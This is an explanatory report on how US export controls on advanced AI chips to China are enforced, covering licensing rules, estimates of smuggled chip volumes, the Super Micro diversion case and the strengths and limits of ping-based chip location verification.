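# Enforcing AI chip export controls: checks on the chip and intelligence about the buyer

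## What the controls restrict and who enforces them

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US government licence to send China the most powerful chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. Officials later extended the controls to more chips, countries and kinds of buyer. Many chips still reach China through intermediaries. Some lawmakers and researchers want to detect these shipments by using chips that can prove their location after export. Others would focus on identifying the buyers.

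An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type that the US company Nvidia introduced in 1999 for computer games. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Nvidia turned towards AI after researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips in 2012 to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photo. AI chips contain billions of transistors and depend on scarce, specialised memory, and only a few companies can make them. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of these chips working together in a data centre.

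US officials want to keep that computing power from China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for its clients, says the controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop and deploy the most capable AI models for both military and civilian uses. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues that chips are a good target for controls because China has plenty of data, factories and skilled people, while computing power is scarce and passes through supply chains that the US and a few allies dominate. US firms accounted for 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia alone for 67 per cent.

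### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules, grants the licences and enforces both. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The BIS rule of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) updated that rule a year later.

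An exporter first classifies the product. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. If the product needs a licence for the country, buyer or purpose involved, the exporter applies to BIS and describes the goods, the quantity and the parties to the deal. Officials from BIS and other departments then review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse by default unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, while "case-by-case review" has no default answer. A licence covers only the deal described in the application.

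The simplest reason an export needs a licence is its destination. Exporting a 3A090 chip to China requires a licence no matter who receives it, and US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

The end user is whoever finally operates the chip. Since 17 November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever that company takes delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May 2026, after exporters had asked whether it still applied. At that time, an exporter needed a licence to sell these chips to a Chinese-owned company in Kuala Lumpur, but not to a Malaysian company there.

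The end use is what the operator runs on the chip. The October 2022 rule treated supercomputing as an end use that could require a licence. Since November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, whatever country the data centres are in.

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user for which its export was not authorised. Remote access, such as a customer in Shanghai renting time on a chip in Malaysia over a network, needs separate rules because the chip does not move.

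Some of these grounds are much harder to police than others. An official can check a destination on a map. To check an end user, the official has to know who owns the company that took delivery, and perhaps who owns that owner. To check an end use, somebody has to know what the chips in the data centre are running.

### Sales to China in December 2026

The US allows some advanced chip sales to China. In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's best, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the change into effect on 15 January 2026 through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews licence applications case by case for chips below two ceilings: 21,000 for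 total processing performance, an index of computing speed, and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth. The H200 and AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, are below both, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are not, so applications to export them still face a presumption of denial.

In return, the exporter must certify that several conditions are met. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the amount American customers have received, and Chinese orders may not delay American ones. An independent US laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan pass through the country, where the government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of any remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

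By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports these figures from the House Foreign Affairs Committee. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

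The Chinese government wants its companies to depend less on American technology and has held back most imports of the chips that the US has approved. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, and that most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the shipments had stopped, but did not say why or for how long.

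US policy in early December 2026 permits these sales case by case, though the main seller has said it is no longer making them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the sales needed no further restriction. Congress may disagree. Scripps News' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026) reported on 2 December that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faces questions from senators about the sales.

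Enforcers still have work to do after a legal sale. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, point out that a buyer can redirect chips after import, that shell companies can hide who benefits, and that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" blurs the line between commercial and military customers. The laboratory test confirms what a chip can do before it leaves the United States, but it doesn't show BIS who uses the chip afterward. Transferring a licensed H200 to a different user inside China requires new permission, which BIS reviews with a presumption of denial, but BIS has no easy way to learn that a transfer has happened.

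### The route of one server

Most AI chips sold abroad never pass through an American laboratory or port. A server bound for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, might use chips that Nvidia designs in California. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that TSMC made more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of these chips as of 2023. Even if the finished chip has never been in the United States, US law applies to it. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over foreign-made goods that derive from American technology.

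Controls can fail even at the foundry. CSIS notes that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, which means TSMC did not know its real customer.

A server maker then buys the Nvidia chips, commonly fits eight of them into one machine, and sells the machine to a distributor. The distributor sells it to a reseller, who sells it to the data centre. US officials can trace the chips fairly well as far as the server maker, because Nvidia is an American company that keeps records of its sales, and BIS can demand to see them. Tracing them further is harder. The distributor and the reseller may both be foreign companies that trade with each other under foreign law, and the only link between the server and its final user may be a form on which somebody has promised that it will go to them.

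In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, who studies the trade at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that American law enforcement has much more trouble noticing a diversion or stepping in because the chips are made abroad. He adds that every resale on the way to the end user gives smugglers another opening.

If an export needs no licence, BIS may have no application on file. AI servers sent to Malaysia needed no licence until November 2026, so long as the buyer had no parent in China or a similarly restricted country. A reseller there could take delivery of a server and send it on. This is transshipment, the sending of goods through a third country on the way to their real destination, and its paperwork looks much like that of ordinary trade. US officials can look for the server through an end-use check, a visit or inquiry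 to confirm that an exported item is with the stated user and serves the stated purpose. Without that check, the server maker's invoice may be the last reliable record of where the server went.

Even a correct address leaves something out. A chip in Singapore, as CSIS observes, might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

Those who exploit these gaps seldom work alone. A diversion network is the buyers, resellers, shippers, financiers and front companies that carry out diversion together. Some members may break no law in their own country, and some may not know they are involved in diversion.

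### Who enforces

BIS does the largest share of enforcement. It gets leads from trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, overseas end-use checks and "voluntary self-disclosures", in which companies report their own violations. It can fine offenders and add foreign companies to the Entity List, which bars anyone from supplying them with controlled goods without a licence.

The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases. Its indictments and the work of investigative journalists have exposed more than ten schemes for smuggling AI chips, Tavenner reports. Prosecutors need evidence that will stand up in court and a defendant they can bring to trial, but in smuggling cases much of the evidence and many of the suspects are abroad.

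US customs officers can hold and inspect cargo as it leaves the country, and they choose what to open partly from the shipping details that exporters file in the government's Automated Export System. They have a real chance of catching a server that a smuggler buys in the United States and ships out under a false description, but no chance of catching one shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, because it never passes through the United States. The licensed H200s are an exception among chips from Taiwan, since the testing requirement brings them across the US border twice.

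Only the intelligence agencies can investigate who is behind a front company or what a buyer intends to do with the machines. They have no power to license or prosecute, so their findings matter only if BIS or the Justice Department can act on them. Tang and Tran ask whether the intelligence agencies are now best placed to make enforcement credible, given how much the controls have come to depend on detailed and timely knowledge of what happens after a sale.

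BIS is in an awkward position among these agencies because the same officials approve exports and police them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up the approval of H200 sales to China. Nvidia, by contrast, describes a review that took more than half a year and ended in strict conditions and limited volumes. BIS also doesn't always write the rules it issues. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November 2026 rule on remote access, credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

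Feldgoise says these agencies cannot stop every shipment, and that the aim is to find and break up the large smuggling rings so that fewer chips get through in future. He thinks the present system is struggling to do even that.

### What is in dispute

In a 2025 critique of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, CSIS wrote that "hardware mandates cannot replace intelligence-driven enforcement." It argued that knowing where a chip is reveals little about who is using it, and that a determined smuggler can fake the location. It recommended that the government improve its ability to track end use, share more information with allies and expand its tools for counterproliferation, which governments first developed to find and disrupt illicit procurement for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes.

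Supporters of chip checks answer that enforcers cannot investigate diversion they never see. BIS receives a tip, a confession or an intelligence report only if somebody has noticed something and chosen to pass it on, whereas a chip that turned up in the wrong country or stopped responding would itself be a lead. Feldgoise, who favours location checks but admits they have serious limitations, compares chip smuggling to an iceberg. The schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed are a minimum, and the scale of the problem depends greatly on whether half or nine tenths of the smuggling remains hidden.

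## Estimating how many chips are diverted

Analysts can estimate the total number of diverted chips by dividing the number investigators know about by the share they detect. For example, 100,000 known chips would imply a total of 200,000 if investigators detect half of all diverted chips, or 1 million if they detect a tenth. Nobody can measure the detection rate directly, because that would require knowing how many chips investigators missed. Errors in the assumed rate also change the estimate more when the rate is low. In this example, lowering the rate from 50 to 40 per cent adds 50,000 chips to the total, while lowering it from 20 to 10 per cent adds 500,000.

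The known cases give only a rough minimum, because prosecutors' charges may not hold up in court, a journalist's source may exaggerate, and a chip that left a warehouse in Malaysia may never have reached China. Researchers therefore lower the total from known cases before dividing it by the estimated share of diversion that comes to light. They can also estimate how many sellers offer banned chips in China and how many chips each one sells.

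### Counting the sellers

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023, the same researchers had estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

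Most of the chips in the estimate go through small shell companies that buy them from resellers in third countries and pass them to vendors in China. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal found about 70 vendors openly advertising banned Nvidia chips, and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist assumed that the real number could be about half or double the 70, and used a range of 38 to 150. They also assumed that the average vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of those ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month each, or 117,000 chips a year in total, which is close to the final estimate.

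They also modelled larger front companies that buy directly from server makers while posing as cloud providers, which rent out computing power. They assumed there were one to ten of these companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. They estimated a 75 per cent chance that the small shells were the only major route in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that both routes operated, and a 5 per cent chance that the whole framework was wrong. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each range and works out the total, and used the spread of the totals as their estimated range.

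The weakest input is sales per vendor. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, so 70 vendors would sell only 14,000. The estimate is ten times higher because reporters also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, so a few vendors may sell far more than the rest. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for banned chips and servers. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, though they warn that some of the listings are probably fake. They also say they looked for ways smuggling could succeed rather than ways it could fail, which may push the number up. The number may also be too low, because they gave large front companies only a one-in-five chance of mattering, and the two biggest cases found since then both involve large buyers in Southeast Asia.

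### Adding up the cases

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, uses both methods. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the computing power in China. The estimate leaves out remote access.

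Epoch AI began by listing every public allegation of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro prosecution accounts for about 141,000 of those H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for about 111,000, which together make up nine tenths of the total. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the chips it imported, at least 136,000 from Nvidia, and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's data centres. The missing chips aren't necessarily in China, so Epoch AI's estimate for Megaspeed ranges from zero to 50,000 chips. For Super Micro, it counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the indictment.

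Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. It based this partly on the detection rates for tax evasion, about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, 33 per cent. It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the estimate still relies on rates for other crimes. Dividing 282,000 by 25 per cent would give 1.1 million, but Epoch AI's median from the case list is about 530,000 because it discounts the allegations first.

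Epoch AI estimated the Chinese end of the trade using Grunewald and Fist's vendor model, which it widened for 2025. It then scaled up the result, assuming that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could in principle find. The median estimate is 700,000.

Some of the same press investigations inform both results, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Epoch AI combined the two by averaging random draws from each, and it acknowledges that this raises the median and narrows the range. The combined range starts at 290,000, while the case list's range starts at 180,000 and the vendor model's at 230,000. The wider, separate ranges are safer to use.

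The headline figures of 140,000 and 660,000 are further apart than the estimates behind them. Grunewald and Fist counted chips over one year, while Epoch AI counted computing power over two. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, one divides its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. On Epoch AI's figures an older A100 counts for about a third of an H100, and a newer B200 for about two and a half. The mix of chips therefore matters a good deal, and smugglers moved towards newer ones in 2025. Epoch AI put the main estimates on a common footing, including one for 2025 by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk:

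| Year | Estimate | Chips: median (90% range) | H100-equivalents: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | Zakaria | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

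For 2024, the two medians differ by only a quarter when both are measured in chips. But Zakaria built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed from the CNAS model, so the agreement partly reflects shared assumptions. All of these estimates stop at the end of 2025, before BIS began approving H200 sales to China and before prosecutors broke up some of the larger operations. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether smuggling has risen or fallen since.

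The value of location checks depends partly on where the true figure falls in this range. If it is at the bottom, most of the smuggled chips have already led to an indictment or an investigation, as Epoch AI points out. Enforcers would then gain little from another source of leads and a lot from more people to follow up the ones they have. If it is at the top, smuggling brings China more computing power than legal channels do, and most of it has gone unnoticed. Grunewald and Fist recommend location checks partly because requiring chips to prove they are outside China would give the government data on the scale of smuggling, as well as individual leads.

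### What public records show

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, searched public records for individual chips and did not estimate the total. It found Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 showing that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Companies without credentials supplied the chips as part of larger contracts. C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. These shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

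Those shipments would hold roughly 440 chips at the price the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip. Adding the 56 gives about 500. If Epoch AI's median is right, about one in a thousand diverted chips appears in public records that name the chip. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume", because it counted only chips the documents mention explicitly.

In a similar search, Costello (2026) at the data company WireScreen examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies in the supply chain. Records like these are better evidence of who wants the chips than of how many are smuggled. Some of the models listed, such as the A800 and H800, were legal to sell to China until October 2023, so a listing may refer to chips sold legally before then.

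Customs statistics offer a check on the larger totals. A shipment of servers from Malaysia to China should appear twice, as a Malaysian export and as a Chinese import. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because China doesn't ban the sale of these chips, so an importer has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, while the exporter has good reason to hide them in Malaysia. The gap may also have innocent causes, such as the two countries classifying the same machine differently, or one recording where a server was made and the other where it was shipped from.

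If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers, at the same price per unit of computing power as in the Super Micro case, it would come to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That would be from one country alone, which makes the very lowest estimates of the total harder to believe.

### The Super Micro case

Most smugglers transship servers through a shell or front company, usually in East or Southeast Asia, which orders them in its own name and sends them on to China, sometimes labelled as tea or toys. Grunewald and Fist note that anyone can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to find out what it is doing.

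In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with using this route to supply China with servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds many of the machines Nvidia's chips go into. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, order servers as if for its own use. It says Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, and that a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

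Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth reached China during a few weeks in April and May 2025, but they give no figure for the rest of the period. They also allege that Company-1 had no room for most of the servers and that most went to China, so Epoch AI uses half the total as the low end of its range for the case.

The sellers did have suspicions. NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a detailed account of the indictment, reports that Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre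 space. For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it. The plea means the largest entry in Epoch AI's list is better supported than it was in April, but it does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion ended up in China.

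Who received the servers is less certain. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites unnamed people who identify Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company behind Thailand's national AI effort, and Alibaba as one of several end customers. Alibaba denies any dealings with OBON or Super Micro, and US authorities have not publicly accused either OBON or Alibaba (Quartz, 2026). In a separate investigation by Taiwanese prosecutors, a court in Taiwan detained two Super Micro employees and an executive of another company, Albatron, over alleged smuggling of servers to China (Stanciuc, *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe*, 2026).

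### What first exposed each case

How investigators found past cases is some guide to how they will find the next ones. Prosecutors seldom explain how a case began, perhaps because that could reveal an informant or a method. The table lists the main US prosecutions, with the earliest warning on the public record for each.

| Case | Alleged scale | Earliest known warning |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (Liaw, Chang and Sun) | $2.5 billion of servers bought by Company-1 | An internal one: compliance staff held shipments as orders grew. What first alerted the government is not established |
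| Zheng, Kelly and English | 750 servers worth $170 million, never delivered | The seller's compliance questions, then the chip maker's failure to verify the end user |
| Florida case (Ho, Raymond, Li and another) | 400 A100 chips | Not established |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100 chips | Not established |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 H100 chips | Not established |

The chip counts for the last three come from Epoch AI's list, which doesn't include how each investigation began. The Justice Department announced the Florida arrests in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

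The attempted purchase through Thailand is the clearest example of a check on the buyer that worked. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers from a Californian company for a Thai firm in October 2023 and certified that they were not going to China. In January 2024, after over $20 million had been paid, English asked the seller to copy Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly into an email about the compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai firm on the email. The next month, the chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand but could not. The sale and a second order for 500 servers both fell through. Prosecutors brought charges two years later, using text messages in which Zheng told Kelly not to mention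 China. The three defendants have not been convicted.

A location check would not have helped in that case, because the chips never left the seller. It might have helped a great deal in the Super Micro case, where compliance staff were already suspicious of the buyer but the auditors they sent could check only boxes and stickers. A dummy server contains no working chip, so it could not have sent a signed reply when asked for its location.

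Journalists and their sources exposed much of the rest of Epoch AI's list. The Information uncovered one case in which a Chinese company bought about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian shell company. The order was so large that Nvidia required an on-site inspection. The deal's broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre, kept the chips there for some weeks in case inspectors came, and then sent them to China. Even an honest inspection of real chips therefore shows only where they are at the time.

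None of these cases is known to have begun with a chip reporting its location. This isn't evidence against location checks, because no rule required chips to report anything. But supporters of the checks can only argue from what the checks should be able to find, while supporters of gathering intelligence about buyers can point to at least one large order that was stopped because someone asked about the buyer.

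### Nvidia's statements

Nvidia knows more about the trade than any other company, and its account has changed. In May 2025 it said "there is no evidence of chip diversion". Tom's Hardware quoted that line while describing a healthy black market for Nvidia chips in China. After the Super Micro indictment in March 2026, Nvidia called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" in a statement published by Fortune (2026), because the company does not service diverted machines. It also described enforcement as "rigorous and effective".

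On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang denied that his earlier statements were lies, saying he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. He also said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

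Nvidia may well have had no evidence of smuggling in 2025, but we can infer little from that about how much there was. Grunewald and Fist point out that exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully, so companies have a reason to do minimal checks and avoid learning where their chips end up. When Nvidia did inspect Megaspeed, it quickly found cause for concern. It stopped selling to the company in June 2025, a month after the "no evidence" statement, because its inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

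## Checking where an exported chip is

After the failed inspections in the Super Micro and Malaysian cases, an enforcer would want a check that is cheap to repeat and that a dummy server cannot pass. The leading candidate is ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server, and a faster reply means a shorter maximum distance.

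### How a timed reply limits the distance

The trusted server, called a landmark server, sits in a known place, usually a data centre. It sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and sends back the signature. The server confirms that the signature came from that chip and records how long the exchange took.

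The challenge has to be new each time, or the owner could record one reply and play it back later from somewhere else. The signature stops a computer closer to the landmark from answering in the chip's place. The reply time limits how far the chip can be from the landmark, because no signal can travel faster than light.

Nvidia's recent AI chips can already produce an attestation, a signed statement about the chip's identity or state. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that a location check would probably need no new hardware. The chip's owner would install new software or firmware, the basic code that runs the chip. The check doesn't need to read the owner's data or see what the chip is computing.

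The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip's distance from the landmark obeys a simple rule:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 3 milliseconds. Light travels about 300,000 km a second, so it covers 900 km in that time, and the chip can be at most 450 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, so if the signal went by fibre, the limit is about 300 km. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, or 26 through fibre.

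Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment delays messages, and the chip needs time to sign. The landmark cannot distinguish these delays from distance, so each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the upper limit on the chip's distance, calculated at the speed of light. A chip 20 km away might take 3 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that it is within 450 km.

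Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's location, because each measurement places the chip within a circle and it must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes ways to combine the measurements, and says chips could also exchange signals with satellites if the chips' owners put up antennas. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. A network concentrated around the countries where smuggling is most likely could be smaller, and its operators could rent servers from cloud companies.

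Export enforcers often need to know only that a chip is not in China. IAPS treats this as separate from, and easier than, finding a chip that could be anywhere. Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a valid reply to the Singapore landmark in under 13 milliseconds would show that a chip is not in China.

### VPNs and added delay

CSIS objected that smugglers could defeat location checks by using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server somewhere else, or by adding artificial delay. Both methods work against some kinds of location check but are much less effective against this one.

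A VPN can't make a chip appear closer to a landmark than it is, although it can fool a website that guesses a visitor's country from an internet address. Suppose a smuggler connects a chip in Shenzhen through a VPN server in Singapore. The landmark's challenge reaches the server almost at once, but it still has to travel to Shenzhen and the signature has to come back, which takes at least 17 milliseconds however the smuggler arranges the connection. The server can't answer the challenge itself because it doesn't have the chip's key.

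Adding delay can make a chip look farther away but not nearer. If the owner of a chip in Shenzhen holds back each reply by 50 milliseconds, the landmark's measurements show only that the chip is somewhere within a very large circle. The delay hides the chip's location, but the owner still cannot show that it is in Singapore.

How much a smuggler gains by delaying a chip's replies depends on who bears the burden of proof. If officials presume that a chip is compliant until a landmark places it in China, delay protects the smuggler, because a slow enough reply could have come from anywhere on Earth. If the owner has to show that the chip is near Singapore, delay ensures that the chip fails the check. AI Frontiers similarly argues that slowed replies would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations and could themselves be a warning sign.

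The later IAPS paper *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that smugglers could use fast private fibre lines to shorten reply times and make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This warning applies to systems that estimate distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, not to the speed-of-light rule above. For example, if the operator assumes that traffic covers 100 km per millisecond, a 26-millisecond round trip suggests a distance of 1,300 km. A chip 2,600 km away on an unusually direct fibre line could reply in the same time. The speed-of-light rule would correctly, though less precisely, put that chip within 3,900 km.

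The operator can therefore choose small circles, which a well-funded smuggler might cheat, or large ones, which nobody can cheat by speeding up the connection. Large circles are good enough to show that a chip in Singapore is not in China. The CSIS objection is right about checks that rely on internet addresses and about careless estimates of distance, but it does not hold for a landmark check that uses the physical limit and that the owner must pass.

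### Stolen keys, silent chips and nearby borders

Key theft is a more serious problem. Someone who copies a chip's key can send the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer at the approved site to answer the challenges. The signature would be valid, and the timing would match the approved site.

The smuggler has the chip and can take it to a laboratory. James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip, where it is very small and hard to remove. But *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design Confidential Compute, the security system that relies on these keys, to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access.

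Each chip has its own key, so a thief would have to repeat the work for every chip. That might make sense for a government, but probably not for a reseller with 200 chips to sell. A flaw that exposed many keys at once would be much worse. An attacker could also take over a landmark and falsify the times it records. An owner might try to reinstall older firmware that lacks the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 appears to have some protection against this, but that it is probably not secure enough and a proper fix could require new chips.

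Many diverted chips would never reply. A chip can reply only once it is installed, switched on and connected to a network, so the check cannot follow it through shipping and storage. Enforcers can use tracking devices for that stage. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities have secretly hidden them in shipments they consider at high risk of diversion. But authorities have to suspect a shipment before they can put a tracker in it, so they still need information about the buyer.

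A chip can also fail to respond for innocent reasons. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, and the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, suggests on-site audits for these centres. Chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would stop responding each year through ordinary failure.

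One silent chip is therefore weak evidence of anything, but the evidence is stronger if one buyer takes delivery of 2,000 chips and none of them ever comes online. That pattern would have been visible in the Super Micro case if prosecutors are right about where most of the servers went.

A smuggler has little reason to let a chip in China contact a landmark, so enforcers should expect missing replies far more often than replies from the wrong place. Someone would then have to call the buyer for an explanation and perhaps visit. An agency without the staff to do this would have a long list of chips that hadn't replied and be unable to tell which had been smuggled.

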